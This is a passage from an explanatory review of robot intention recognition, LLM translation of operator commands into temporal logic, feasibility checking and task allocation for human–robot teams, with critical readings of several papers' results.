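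The theory has three principles. Non-procrastination means the robot carries out an intended action as soon as it can. Persistence means it keeps an unfulfilled intention. Relevance means it considers only observations that bear on its current action or goal. The program stores each "activity" as a named pair of a goal and a plan. It has physical actions, such as picking up a book, and "mental" actions for starting and stopping an activity. A person can select or abandon the goal. When a relevant observation conflicts with the record, the program finds an explanation for it, then checks whether the plan can still succeed.

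Gomez and colleagues compared this with a planner that monitors only the outcome of its current action. The robot had to move objects such as books to particular places in a simulated four-room office. They ran about 800 paired trials of each scenario.

| Scenario | Goal achieved, ordinary planner | Goal achieved, with intentions |
|---|---|---|
| No surprises | 100% | 100% |
| Someone else completes the task | 100% | 100% |
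| An object isn't where the plan needs it | 72% | 100% |
| An object turns up somewhere unexpected | 73% | 100% |
| Someone removes an object already delivered | 0% | 100% |
| All scenarios | 74% | 100% |

When somebody else had completed the task, both robots succeeded, but the ordinary planner took about three times as long because it searched for a book that was already in the library. When nothing unexpected happened, the ordinary planner needed less than half the planning time and about four-fifths of the total time of the robot that used the theory.

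The 0 per cent follows almost directly from the comparison system's design, since a robot that ignores delivered objects can't detect that one has gone. The simulations also left out errors in sensing and movement. Gomez and colleagues then ran about 50 physical trials each with a robot arm at a table and a wheeled robot indoors, and report that the robots achieved their goals. These results measure whether robots complete tasks after a surprise, not how well they recognise what a person wants.

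The same line of theory can be applied to people, though. Gomez and colleagues cite work by Gabaldon in which an outside observer uses the principles of non-procrastination and persistence to infer what an agent has done and what it intends to do next. By these principles, if the technician has isolated the pump and is free to open the valve, she should do so now. If she took a coffee break first, she would violate non-procrastination even though her intent hadn't changed.

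### Listening to the planning meeting

Teams often discuss a plan before they carry it out, and a robot that could follow the discussion would have less to infer from movements. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (Kim, Chacha and Shah, 2013) describes a program designed to recover the final plan from such a conversation. The researchers recruited 23 two-person teams and asked each to plan a rescue by text chat. In the scenario, radioactive material had leaked in a building, medical crews had to assess patients, a mechanic had to repair valves, and a robot had to inspect every room before people went in. There were more than a trillion possible plans.

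People don't dictate plans neatly. One participant proposed an order of rooms and then wrote "Oops", followed by a different order. On average, 19 per cent of the actions mentioned in a conversation didn't make it into the final plan. The program therefore combines a logical check with a probabilistic model of the conversation, and searches for a plan that does well on both:

1. A logical checker tests whether a candidate plan achieves the goals and obeys the constraints. Before the program looks at the conversation, it gives each valid plan a weight of e^10, about 22,000, and each invalid plan a weight of 1.
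2. A probabilistic model estimates how likely the team's messages would be if they had agreed on that candidate. It allows for mistakes, so one stray message doesn't rule out a plan.
3. The program repeatedly alters the candidate, for example by moving an action to another step, and uses the combined score to decide whether to accept the change.

The program uses the validity check as a prior, which makes invalid plans less likely without ruling them out. This matters because the team may have agreed on an invalid plan, and the program can still infer it given enough evidence in the conversation.

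To see how much the logic contributed, Kim and colleagues also ran the program without it and with errors in the logical description.

| Logical description | Agreed actions recovered | Discarded actions rejected | Correct order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.2% | 71.0% | 85.8% | 83.0% |
| One patient and one robot missing | 91.4% | 67.9% | 84.1% | 81.1% |
| Robot-first safety rule missing | 90.8% | 68.5% | 84.2% | 81.1% |
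| None | 88.8% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 76.8% |

Logic helped most with the order of actions, adding more than 12 points, probably because people in a chat often don't state the order when the task makes it obvious.

The headline figure of 83 per cent is an average of three partial scores, so it doesn't mean that 83 per cent of plans were inferred correctly. The inferred plans left out about one in 13 of the agreed actions and kept 29 per cent of the discarded ones. In a building with a radiation leak, a single ordering error could send a medic into a room before the robot. When Kim and colleagues demonstrated the method with a physical robot, they had the human planners confirm the inferred plan before the robot carried it out.

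Without the safety rule, the checker classes a plan that sends people in first as valid, yet the accuracy score drops by only two points (third row of the table). The small drop suggests that the program is robust, but it doesn't show that its plans are safe. The score measures how closely the result resembles the team's plan, and it gives a dangerous mistake no more weight than a harmless one.

The program also relied on analysts to convert every message into a formal list of actions by hand. The model ignores the order in which messages arrive, so it gives a correction no more weight than the statement it corrects. *Learning to infer final plans in human team planning*, by Kim, Woicik and colleagues, describes a later model trained to make the inference by reinforcement learning (learning from a reward signal). This model still starts from a processed form of the conversation and uses models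 of the planning domain to guide its search.

### Adding logic to a neural network

On a real site, nobody labels the technician's movements by hand. A neural network can extract actions and intentions from video, but its outputs may contradict one another. For example, it might label a person's activity "eating" and its purpose "confrontation". In *Neuro-Symbolic Graph Transformers for Hierarchical Intention Recognition from Multimodal Human Activity Sequences*, Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues (2026) try to reduce such contradictions by adding logic to the network's training.

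Soleimani and colleagues' network, a transformer (the architecture behind most language models), labels each episode at four levels: 58 actions such as drinking, 39 activities, 28 low-level intentions such as taking a drink break, and 8 high-level intentions such as an office work session. They derive 487 rules from a hierarchy that specifies which labels can go together. For instance, an activity must serve at least one of its permitted low-level intentions.

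Training penalizes the network for breaking these rules. If the network gives "eating food" a probability of 0.9 but gives no permitted intention more than 0.3, the penalty is the difference, 0.6. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the probability of a permitted intention or lowering the probability of the activity. Either change makes the labels more consistent, but the rule doesn't indicate which is closer to the truth.

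The team tested the logic term on a plain version of the network and on one whose attention mechanism also used a graph of the hierarchy.

| Network | Consistent episodes, without → with logic | Action accuracy, without → with logic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.42% → 77.02% | 86.96% → 87.02% |
| With graph | 76.40% → 78.79% | 87.32% → 87.37% |

The logic raised consistency by 2.60 and 2.39 points but barely changed the scores at each separate level. This means the labels fit together better, though the network was not noticeably better at recognising what people were doing.

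Consistent labels can easily be wrong. In this hierarchy, walking away from someone can belong to a friendly departure or to the aftermath of a hostile encounter. If the network confuses the two and its other labels match the mistake, the labels still satisfy every rule. The results suggest that such errors are common. The full system's labels were consistent in 78.79 per cent of test episodes, but the activities and both levels of intention were all correct in only 36.90 per cent. At least 41 per cent of episodes therefore had labels that were consistent but partly wrong. For combinations of intentions that weren't in the training data, the labels were consistent in 72.15 per cent of episodes and entirely correct in 13.63 per cent.

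Even the answers counted as correct come from the designers. Soleimani and colleagues derived both the intention labels and the logic rules from the same hierarchy, so, as they acknowledge, the consistency score is not independent evidence of reasoning. They used a program to assemble the episodes from short laboratory recordings, so the people recorded had no "office work session" in mind, and nobody asked them what they did intend.

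### Goals nobody listed

All these methods depend on a designer's list of possible goals, plans or intentions. If the technician is doing something that isn't on the list, the program can't recognise it and may not show that it has failed. An exact-cover search will at least return no result, but Ramírez and Geffner's formula always divides a total probability of 1 among the listed goals. If the list contains only "drain the tank" and "fetch a tool" when she runs to an injured colleague, the formula will divide the probability between those two goals, and may strongly favour draining the tank if the valve happens to be in her direction. A designer could add an entry for "something else", but a planner can't plan for an unspecified goal, so the designer would have to guess its likelihood.

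Conversation can fill some gaps in a program's description. In the rescue experiment, the program lost only two points when its description omitted a patient and a robot, presumably because the teams still mentioned them. Methods that infer a temporal-logic formula from demonstrations don't need a fixed list of goals, but the formula can express only conditions that can be built from its atomic propositions.

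People also have reasons for their movements that a cost model omits. The technician may always use the west door because the east one sticks. Her choice would then be no evidence of her goal, but the calculation would still raise the probability of draining from 0.50 to 0.64. A designer who expects inefficient behaviour can lower β, which makes the program more cautious but means it learns less from each action. At β = 0.1, the same observation raises the probability only to 0.52.

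## How does an instruction become a formula?

A robot has less to infer when the operator tells it what she wants, but someone or something still has to turn her sentence into a formula. This used to take an engineer trained in temporal logic, but large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text, can now draft the formula from an ordinary sentence.

### From sentence to formula

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, divide the work into steps. Lifting finds the phrases that will become atomic propositions and puts placeholders in their place. Translation turns what is left into logic. Grounding ties each placeholder to a condition that the robot's software can check. If the operator speaks instead of typing, the software must also transcribe her words first. Her instruction from the industrial site might go through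 these stages:

| Step | Result | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | "Inspect the tank, then report, and keep away from the crew" | "Crew" becomes "crane" |
| Lifting | "p1, then p2, and keep away from p3" | The last phrase is missing, so the limit disappears |
| Translation | F(p1 and F p2) and G(not p3) | F p1 and F p2, which allows the only report to come before the inspection |
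| Grounding | p1 is inspect, p2 is report, p3 is near_crew | p1 refers to the wrong tank |

Published accuracy figures often exceed 90 per cent, but English and colleagues point out that these figures usually cover only the formula with placeholders. Their benchmark also tests grounding, in a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. In the warehouse, the software has to match "the glass for alcoholic beverage" to the object labelled wine_glass. English and colleagues found that existing systems reliably replaced phrases with placeholders and translated the result into logic, but struggled with grounding. A grounding error can send a robot to the wrong tank even when the logic is right.

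STL adds numbers, and with them more chances for error. In an example from Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, the phrases "within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" have to become

F[0,1800](altitude > 3048 and speed ≥ 102.89)

in seconds, metres and metres per second. Their system leaves the conversions to ordinary calculation tools, while the language model decides which calculations the sentence needs. That removes arithmetic slips, but no calculator can supply a number the operator never gave, such as the three metres behind "keep away".

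Even the brackets matter. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, found that misplaced parentheses caused most of the mistakes in their tests. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the correct formula is

F(monument_3 and photo and G monument_3)

but the model wrote

F(monument_3 and photo) and G monument_3

The second version requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step onwards, so a robot that starts anywhere else has already failed. Software could catch this particular error without knowing what the operator meant, by checking whether the robot can satisfy the formula.

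### Checking whether the mission is possible

Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, built a check of this kind, which they call an STL feasibility filter. It runs before any planning:

1. An LLM receives the command and a map. It returns an STL formula and a list that defines each proposition, for example by the coordinates of an area.
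2. The filter splits the formula into subformulas joined by "and".
3. For each subformula, it computes a backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the vehicle could satisfy that subformula. The calculation takes account of how the vehicle moves and what might disturb it. If the vehicle's actual starting state is in the set, the subformula is feasible.
4. If every subformula is feasible, a planner computes a route. Otherwise the filter rejects the mission and passes the infeasible subformulas to the LLM, which explains the problem to the operator and asks her to change the command.

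Splitting lets the filter check the parts in parallel and tell the operator which part is at fault. It uses three rewriting rules, shown here without their time windows:

| Original | Replacement | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| G(p and q) | G p and G q | Yes |
| p U q | G p and F q | No, the replacement is stricter |
| F(p and q) | G p and F q | No, the replacement is stricter |

A designer can choose to use only the first rule (level 0), the first two (level 1) or all three (level 2).

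### What the tests showed

Choi and colleagues tried the filter in three scenarios. In the first, a virtual school bus had to leave at 8:30 a.m., visit three pick-up points and return to its start within 30 minutes. The mission was impossible because the third pick-up point could be reached only through a school zone that was closed from 8 to 9.

The researchers asked three LLMs for a formula and for an opinion on whether the mission was feasible. GPT-4o rated it feasible, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 rated it challenging but potentially feasible. The filter rejected all three formulas. This example supports relying on a calculation rather than on a model's opinion of its own output, but it covers only one mission, and newer models had overtaken all three by the time the paper appeared.

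Choi and colleagues say that the filter caught a flaw in the translation. It would be more accurate to say that it caught a flaw in the mission, since a perfect translation would have been infeasible too. The formulas did contain translation errors, which are visible in the paper's appendix:

- Llama 4 required the bus to visit the pick-up points in a fixed order, which nobody had asked for.
- GPT-4o misplaced an obstacle and left its lower half unprotected. It also closed a construction zone for the first 26 time steps, although the work was not due to begin until the next day.
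- No model placed the return after the pick-ups. GPT-4o's formula, for instance, requires the bus to be at its starting point at some time during the mission, and it is there when it sets off.

The mission in the second scenario was feasible. A vehicle had 30 seconds to reach two goals, g1 and g2, while staying inside permitted areas and avoiding obstacles. It was not allowed to enter area t1 before reaching g1, or area t2 before reaching g2. GPT-4o wrote the formula, the filter accepted it, and a small Crazyflie quadrotor flew the resulting route. Planning took 286 seconds with the original formula and 41 seconds with the level 1 version.

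The researchers then altered the formula by hand to require the vehicle to be in g2 and in a distant area at the same time. The filter identified exactly that subformula. The LLM used it to explain clearly that the two areas were too far apart to occupy simultaneously, and suggested visiting them separately.

The third scenario measured planning time. The researchers wrote a feasible formula themselves and planned from it 100 times in its original form and at each level of splitting. With splitting, the average planning time fell from about 54 seconds to between 24 and 29. All the routes satisfied the constraints, and the quadrotor flew them successfully.

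The work is about human–autonomy teaming, but no operators took part, and nobody measured whether people understood the feedback, gave better commands after reading it or were safer.

### What the filter gets wrong

The stricter rewriting rules can make the filter reject a mission that the robot could complete. Suppose Robot C has to be at the tank with its lamp on at some moment in the next ten minutes:

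F[0,600](lamp_on and at_tank)

At level 2, this becomes

G[0,600] lamp_on and F[0,600] at_tank

The lamp now has to be on for the whole ten minutes. If it is off when the mission starts, the first subformula is false and the filter rejects the mission, even though the robot could drive to the tank and then switch on its lamp. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these rules are conservative. Any run that satisfies the stricter formula also satisfies the original, so the error is on the cautious side.

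Checking the subformulas separately causes the opposite mistake. Imagine a robot with a top speed of 1 unit per second that must visit a point 4 units to its left and a point 4 units to its right within 5 seconds:

F[0,5] left and F[0,5] right

The robot can reach either point in 4 seconds, so both subformulas pass. Visiting both takes 12 seconds, 4 to reach the first and 8 more to cross to the second. Choi and colleagues concede that their filter can miss such conflicts and leave the problem to future work. The planner should still fail to find a route, so the robot wouldn't set out on an impossible mission. But the operator would lose the benefit of the filter, because she wouldn't learn which parts of her command conflict.

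The most serious limit is that the filter accepts a mistranslation if it is feasible. It checks the formula against the vehicle and the map, but not against what the operator meant. If the school zone had been open, the filter would not have caught the missing return journey.

The second scenario contains an error of this sort. The command barred the vehicle from t1 only until it had reached g1, which is (not t1) U g1. GPT-4o put an "always" in front:

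G((not t1) U g1)

The rule now applies at every moment, so a vehicle that has visited g1 and moved on is still barred from t1. The filter accepted the formula, which was correct by its own standard, and no harm followed because the quadrotor could finish without entering t1. People make such mistakes too, as in the third scenario, where the researchers describe t1 as opening after the vehicle reaches g1 but print a formula that opens it after g2.

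A feasibility check has some chance of exposing extra restrictions like GPT-4o's, because they make a formula harder to satisfy. Leaving out a restriction can't make that check fail. If an LLM drops "keep away from the crew", every route that was feasible before is still feasible, and routes that pass right beside people become feasible too.

### Translation with a stated success rate

ConformalNL2LTL translates instructions into formulas and lets the user choose a target, such as 95 per cent correct translations. It asks for help when it is too uncertain to meet that target. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a model's performance on known examples to decide how many possible answers to keep for a new one.

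The program builds an LTL formula one piece at a time, where a piece is an operator or an atomic proposition:

1. It asks a first LLM, GPT-4o in the experiments, for the next piece ten times.
2. It discards invalid answers, merges synonyms and calculates each remaining answer's share of the total.
3. It keeps every answer whose share reaches a threshold. If only one is left, that answer becomes part of the formula.
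4. If several are left, it puts the same question to a second LLM, DeepSeek v3, and keeps only the answers that pass the threshold for both models.
5. If there are still several, the user chooses. If none of them is right, she stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

Sundarsingh and colleagues illustrate the second step with five answers about what a robot should pick up: "red box" twice, "red package", "green bottle" and a meaningless string. The program drops the string and treats "red package" as another name for "red box". The box then has 0.75 of the remaining answers and the bottle 0.25. Only the box passes a threshold of 0.3, but both pass a threshold of 0.2, in which case the program consults the second model.

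The threshold comes from a calibration set of commands whose correct formulas are already known. For each command, the researchers find the lowest share that either model gave to the correct answer at any step of the translation. They subtract this share from 1 to get the command's score, which is high if either model gave the correct answer a low share at any step. With 200 calibration commands and a target of 95 per cent, the program takes the 191st smallest score, q, and sets the threshold at 1 − q.

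The guarantee depends on how the new command's score ranks against the other 200. If the new command comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 201 positions in the sorted list. The probability that the score is no higher than q is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95 per cent. When the score is no higher than q, the correct answer passes the threshold at every step, so it is either the only answer left or among those the user can choose.

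Sundarsingh and colleagues tested this on robot delivery and transport commands, in ten rounds of 20 test commands for each target. They then tested the program on unfamiliar tasks, such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring, while keeping the same kind of calibration data.

| Target | Correct, familiar tasks | Familiar commands needing the user | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar commands needing the user |
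|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks, the results are close to the targets, and the small shortfalls are to be expected with samples of this size. The second model saved the user a great deal of work, since without it the program needed her help with 30 to 36.5 per cent of commands. Calibration also mattered. A version that took GPT-4o's most frequent answer and never asked for help translated 87.4 per cent of a similar set of commands correctly.

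### What the guarantee assumes

The rank argument fails if new commands differ from the calibration set. The right-hand side of the table shows that, with a target of 99 per cent, the program failed on 15.5 per cent of unfamiliar commands but asked the user about only 6 per cent. The program measures disagreement among a model's answers, so it may not ask when the model gives the same wrong answer ten times. An operator who relied on the 99 per cent figure would get little warning that it no longer applied.

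The proof also assumes that the user picks the correct answer whenever it is among the options, though people may find formulas hard to judge. The calibration set determines which answers count as correct. When a command had more than one legitimate reading, the researchers chose the one they had in mind and counted any others as errors.

The 99 per cent success rate is an average over commands, so the rate for the longest or most dangerous ones could be lower. A site that issues 100 commands a day at that rate should expect about one failure a day. Under the guarantee, a robot that photographs the wrong monument and one that fails to avoid the crew count as equal failures.

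### Systems that can refuse

Two successors from 2026 allow the software to withhold its output. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks each finished formula in two ways. It translates the command five times and measures how often the results agree. It also has one LLM turn the formula back into English and another compare this with the original command. The program withholds the formula if these checks make it more suspect than a calibrated threshold allows.

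Agreement between repeated translations was a poor guide to whether they were correct. Even when GPT-5.2's repeated STL translations were consistent, 37.5 per cent were wrong. Overall, it got 48 per cent wrong, despite having 20 worked examples to follow. Some of these errors probably reflect the benchmark rather than the model's understanding. The benchmark pairs 114 of its instructions with conflicting formulas, and a smaller model trained for it was wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, perhaps because it had learned the benchmark's conventions.

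With a risk budget of 10 per cent, the program accepted 34.7 per cent of GPT-5.2's STL translations and none of its LTL translations. The budget limits wrong accepted formulas as a share of all commands, including those the program withholds. If the program used the whole budget for the STL translations, about 29 per cent of the formulas it accepted would be wrong.

Wang and colleagues also screen out instructions that look unlike the calibration data, which addresses the main weakness of ConformalNL2LTL. They tried six mismatches in difficulty between the calibration and test commands, and the screen lowered the rate of accepted errors in five. For instance, when they calibrated on moderately complex commands and tested on harder ones, the rate fell from 12.3 to 7.6 per cent. The rate stayed at 15.1 per cent in the sixth case, when they calibrated on the hardest commands and tested on the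 moderate ones.

*NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) handles disagreement differently. Its program asks an LLM for ten complete formulas, groups those with the same meaning and joins the most common versions with "and". If one version of the tank instruction allows a premature report and another forbids it, the combined formula forbids it, and a robot that obeys it satisfies both versions. Calibration determines how many versions to combine. If they contradict one another, or the vehicle can't satisfy them all, the program outputs no controller (the software that steers the vehicle).

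They tested it on a simulated vehicle moving among coloured regions. When the program used a single formula, 22.68 per cent of commands led to a controller whose formula didn't guarantee the intended behaviour. With a risk budget of 15 per cent, the program combined up to three versions of the formula and reduced that share to 13.49 per cent, while still issuing a controller for 84.55 per cent of commands. With a budget of 10 per cent, it rejected every command.

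Joining formulas can't restore a limit that the model left out of every version. Combining every distinct version raised the share of commands with a satisfiable formula that guaranteed the intended behaviour from 72.61 to 82.22 per cent, but more than one in six still lacked one. The test commands come from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), which describes generating the formulas first and then putting them into English with templates such as "always … holds". People giving orders on an industrial site rarely talk like that, so their commands may be harder to translate.

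## How does a planner decide who does what?

The formula for the tank inspection doesn't specify which robot does which part. An engineer can assign the roles by hand when there are two robots, but with forty robots and new emergencies every few minutes, software has to assign them and update the assignments as the mission goes on. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for drones, ground vehicles and legged robots responding to an accident at a chemical plant. A search guided by automata assigns tasks to groups of robots, an LLM breaks each task into subtasks, and an optimiser matches the subtasks to individual robots. Human operators can correct the result at each stage.

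### Rules that wait for an event

Nobody knows at the start how many fires or casualties there will be, so the mission formula combines the planned work with a rule for each kind of event:

planned_work and G(fire → F extinguish) and G(casualty → F rescue)

The arrow means "if … then". Whenever the robots observe a fire, they must eventually extinguish it, and whenever they observe a casualty, they must eventually rescue that person.

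Such rules are weaker than they look. They set no deadline, so a rescue an hour later still counts. A single rescue also satisfies the rule for two casualties, unless each casualty has a separate proposition. Chen and colleagues' software creates a separate task for each casualty it detects. A rule also doesn't apply if the robots fail to recognise the event that triggers it. In one episode, the software classified green smoke as a resource that the robots could use, and an expert relabelled it as a toxic gas fire. Until she did, the robots could have ignored the gas without violating any rule about gas.

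For the chemical plant, experts wrote a longer formula based on emergency guidelines. Chen and colleagues say that it puts rescues before all other tasks. The part that is meant to do so reads, in the notation used here,

G((trapped or poisoned) U (rescue and monitor))

By the standard rules of LTL, this doesn't put rescues first. It requires that at every moment either a monitored rescue is under way, or someone is trapped or poisoned and stays so until one happens. It doesn't mention fires, so it can't make them wait, and it is false of a plant where everyone is safe. A rule that did hold back the firefighting would be

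G(casualty → ((not extinguish) U rescue))

Chen and colleagues also give a diagram of task order that does put rescues first, so their software may have used a different version of the formula. But a proof that the robots satisfied the printed formula would not show that they saved people before property.

### A fire and a casualty

Suppose the robots find one casualty and one gas fire, and the operator wants the rescue finished before anyone tackles the fire. The automaton then has three useful states: Start, Rescued and Done. Only a rescue leads out of Start, and only extinguishing the fire leads from Rescued to Done.

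Two groups are available. Group 1 has a drone and a wheeled vehicle, and Group 2, which is already beside the casualty, has a robot dog and a tracked vehicle. Either group can fight the fire, which is a 20-second drive from both, but only the dog can carry out a rescue. A rescue takes 40 seconds and fighting a fire takes 45, which are the average times in Chen and colleagues' simulation.

The search builds a tree of partial assignments. Each one records what every group has been given so far and which automaton states those tasks lead to. Its score, which should be as low as possible, is

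latest finishing time + a × total cost + b × steps left in the automaton

The designer chooses the weights a and b. Here a is 0.1, b is 10, and cost is the number of seconds the groups spend driving and working.

| Partial assignment | Latest finish | Total cost | Steps left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Group 2 rescues | 40 | 40 | 1 | 54 |
| Group 2 rescues, Group 1 extinguishes | 85 | 105 | 0 | 95.5 |
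| Group 2 rescues, then extinguishes | 105 | 105 | 0 | 115.5 |

The search adds one task to one group at a time:

1. From the empty assignment, it can't add the fire, because the automaton has no such transition from Start. It can't give the rescue to Group 1 either, because that group has no dog. The only option is to send Group 2 to the casualty.
2. With the automaton now in Rescued, either group can take the fire. Group 1 can drive there during the rescue and start work at 40 seconds. Group 2 has to finish the rescue first and then drive.
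3. Both complete assignments reach Done, and the search picks the one with the lower score, in which Group 1 puts out the fire.

To save time, the search drops any partial assignment if another is at least as good on each group's finishing time and cost and on each mission's progress. It also avoids building the full graph of robot positions and automaton states, and it can return a usable plan before it has finished looking for the best one.

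Because of the order rule, Group 1 has the fire out at 85 seconds instead of 65. That delay is necessary if the operator wanted the rescue first because water on a gas fire could scald the casualty. It is pointless if her reason was that robots were scarce, since Group 1 can't help with the rescue anyway, yet the formula is the same in both cases.

### From tasks to robots

"Extinguish the gas fire" is still too vague for a robot to carry out. The software searches a library of emergency plans for the one closest in meaning to the task, and gives it to an LLM along with the group's skills and any resources the cameras have found. The LLM analyses the plan, drafts a guide to the steps and their dependencies, and then writes one or more sequences of subtasks. The library's plan for a gas fire is an inspection, then shutting off the valve or spraying water, then monitoring. In Chen and colleagues'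 fleet, only the dogs can operate valves, so Group 1 has to use water. If nobody has found water yet, the software adds a subtask to search for it.

An optimiser then chooses a sequence and a robot for each subtask. It minimises the time at which the last subtask ends, under these conditions:

- Each robot has the skills for its subtasks and does one at a time.
- Subtasks that depend on others wait for them.
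- The estimated failure probabilities of the chosen subtasks add up to no more than a set limit.

If the search for water has a 20 per cent chance of failing and the spraying has a 5 per cent chance, the total is 25 per cent, which is within a limit of 30 per cent but above a limit of 20 per cent. The probability that at least one subtask fails is never higher than this sum, so the limit is cautious if the estimates are right.

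The published version of this optimisation assigns each subtask to *at most* one robot, but no constraint requires that the subtask be assigned at all. An empty schedule would therefore satisfy every constraint and finish soonest. The working program did send out robots, so it presumably contains a requirement missing from the published version.

The optimiser plans only a few subtasks ahead and runs again as the robots make progress, so the system can recover from surprises. For one simulated gas fire, the preferred plan needed a metal mesh. A drone searched for two minutes without finding one, so the software switched to a plan that used water. The drone found water within 35 seconds, and a ground vehicle fetched and sprayed it in another 30. Unlike STEAM's role repair, which replaces a failed team member, this system can also switch to a different method.

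### Results in simulation

In the main demonstration, one operator supervised 40 robots in five groups for 11 minutes. The system split 41 tasks into 155 subtasks, and all the ordering constraints held. Chen and colleagues count 140 interface operations, about one every five seconds, though they describe the operator's involvement as sparse. Many of the operations were checks of what the cameras had identified.

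They also compared the system with seven others that use LLMs to plan for robots. It completed 96 per cent of its tasks, and the best of the others completed 76 per cent. The paper's abstract gives this difference of 20 percentage points as a relative improvement of "26%". The lead was larger in the number of tasks completed, at 72.6 against 31.3.

These gaps are large, but the systems differ in many ways. By Chen and colleagues' description, only two of the seven rivals included human checks. At least one rival also used a formal temporal planner. The researchers removed parts of their own system one at a time to find out which mattered. Plan quality here means closeness to expert-written plans.

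| Version | Plan quality | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9.8 | 97.6 |
| No plan library | 5.4 | 47.3 |
| No human verification | 5.9 | 57.4 |
| No analysis of the retrieved plan | 7.1 | 65.1 |
| No guide to the subtasks | 7.8 | 69.7 |

The two most valuable parts were the human-written library and the operator. The operator's checks raised average planning time from 2.5 to 15.2 seconds, but plans made without them were much further from the experts' plans.

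Neither this table nor the supplement reports a version of the system without temporal logic, so the experiments can't show how much the logic contributed. Chen and colleagues say the logic achieved 100 per cent accuracy in temporal planning, but a search that takes only permitted transitions should always satisfy the ordering in its automaton, so that figure is weak evidence that the ordering was what anyone wanted. The rival LiP-LLM represents the order of tasks with a dependency graph instead of temporal logic, and uses an optimiser to schedule them. It made one assignment error where the other rivals made at least four, and it matched the new system for consistency between repeated runs. Explicit structure seems to help, but it may not have to be temporal logic.

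The counts of finished tasks also call for some caution. When different LLMs were tested in the system, a small Llama 3 model generated subtasks successfully only 14 per cent of the time and scored 4.2 for plan quality, yet it reportedly finished 60 tasks, more than any other model. GPT-5 generated subtasks successfully every time and scored 8.6, but finished 44 tasks.

### Eighteen volunteers

Chen and colleagues then recruited 18 volunteers, three of whom had relevant professional expertise. After training, the volunteers worked through three scenarios of increasing difficulty. The researchers compared planning by hand to planning with the system's help, and recorded heart rate, skin response and questionnaire ratings.

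Average plan quality rose from 7.9 to 9.0 with the system. Non-experts cut their planning time from 101 seconds to 48, and the average number of interactions fell from 3.49 to 0.79. The experts used the interface more than the others (1.1 interactions against 0.3) and produced better plans (9.8 against 9.0). With only three experts, that comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the finding that plans get worse when human checks are removed. A person may rarely intervene because the system is trustworthy, or because they don't know enough to see what is wrong with its plan.

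According to the abstract, the system "lowers physiological stress by 49%", but in the body of the paper that figure comes from NASA-TLX workload ratings. The body reports an 11.2 per cent reduction in psychological stress, based on heart rate and skin response, and, in the same passage, an 11.5 per cent reduction in cognitive workload. The volunteers clearly found the assisted version easier, but the paper doesn't show a large physiological change.

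The study also provides little evidence about whether the logic itself helped. Planning for a swarm by hand is hard work, and almost any competent automation should reduce it. A fairer test of the formal model would have given volunteers the same interface, library and LLM with and without the automata.

### Eight robots on a model site

The hardware trial took place on a miniature industrial plant measuring 16 by 14 metres, with staged fires, casualties and a leaking tank. Three operators supervised two drones, four wheeled vehicles and two robot dogs. The robots completed all eight tasks (33 subtasks) in ten minutes, and Chen and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate on hardware. Each operator intervened 16 times on average, and workload ratings were 56 per cent lower than with manual operation. Because three people supervised eight robots, the trial doesn't test whether one person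 can supervise forty.

The specification was supposed to put rescues first, but in one episode the software queued a rescue behind a fire. At 420 seconds, a vehicle fighting a fire detected an injured person. Its group had no robot that could carry out a rescue, so within seconds the software passed the task to another group. That group was also fighting a fire, and the software scheduled the rescue for after it. The robots began the rescue at about 490 seconds. The delay may have been sensible, since abandoning a fire can be dangerous, and the rule "eventually rescue" was still satisfied. But an operator who had been told that rescues take priority might have expected a robot to leave at once.

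Chen and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Their planner assumes that robots can reliably carry out actions such as "acquire water". They call this optimistic, because legged robots struggle to handle equipment on rough ground and drones can't carry much. The planner also assumes perfect, continuous communication, which disasters tend to destroy. They suggest that robots could exchange data at scheduled meetings, though this would add some delay. For now they regard the system as a research prototype.

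### Describing a team without naming its members

In Chen and colleagues' system, the formula sets the order of tasks, and the size and make-up of a team come from separate tables of skills. Fawcett and Konidaris (2026), in *Teaming Linear Temporal Logic*, put the team into the formula itself. In their language, TeamingLTL, "inspect" is true if any member of the relevant group is inspecting. The user never names a robot, and describes the cooperation with a few extra operators:

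| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [p] | A team that shares no members with other teams satisfies p |
| 3p | Three separate teams each satisfy p |
| A p | A single robot satisfies the whole of p |
| E p | Every robot satisfies p |
| {p} | If any robots are assigned to this team, they satisfy p |

For the tank, A F(inspect and F report) makes one robot do both parts, while F(inspect and F report) lets them be divided. E G(not near_crew) applies the distance rule to every robot, including any that join the fleet later. Fawcett and Konidaris write their rule for dispatching emergency services to a large fire along these lines:

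large_fire → [3 fire_unit and police and ambulance] U E(not large_fire)

A team of three fire units, a police unit and an ambulance must keep working until every agent agrees that the fire is over.

Software translates these expressions into ordinary LTL by adding a proposition for each robot's membership of each team. With n robots and team expressions nested d deep, the number of terms grows roughly as n to the power d. Existing tools can then use the translated formula to build a controller that responds correctly to every input the model allows. Such a controller offers a stronger guarantee than a good plan for the present situation, but building it takes far more computation. Fawcett and Konidaris could build controllers for up to eight robots in their recycling demonstration before the computing time became prohibitive.

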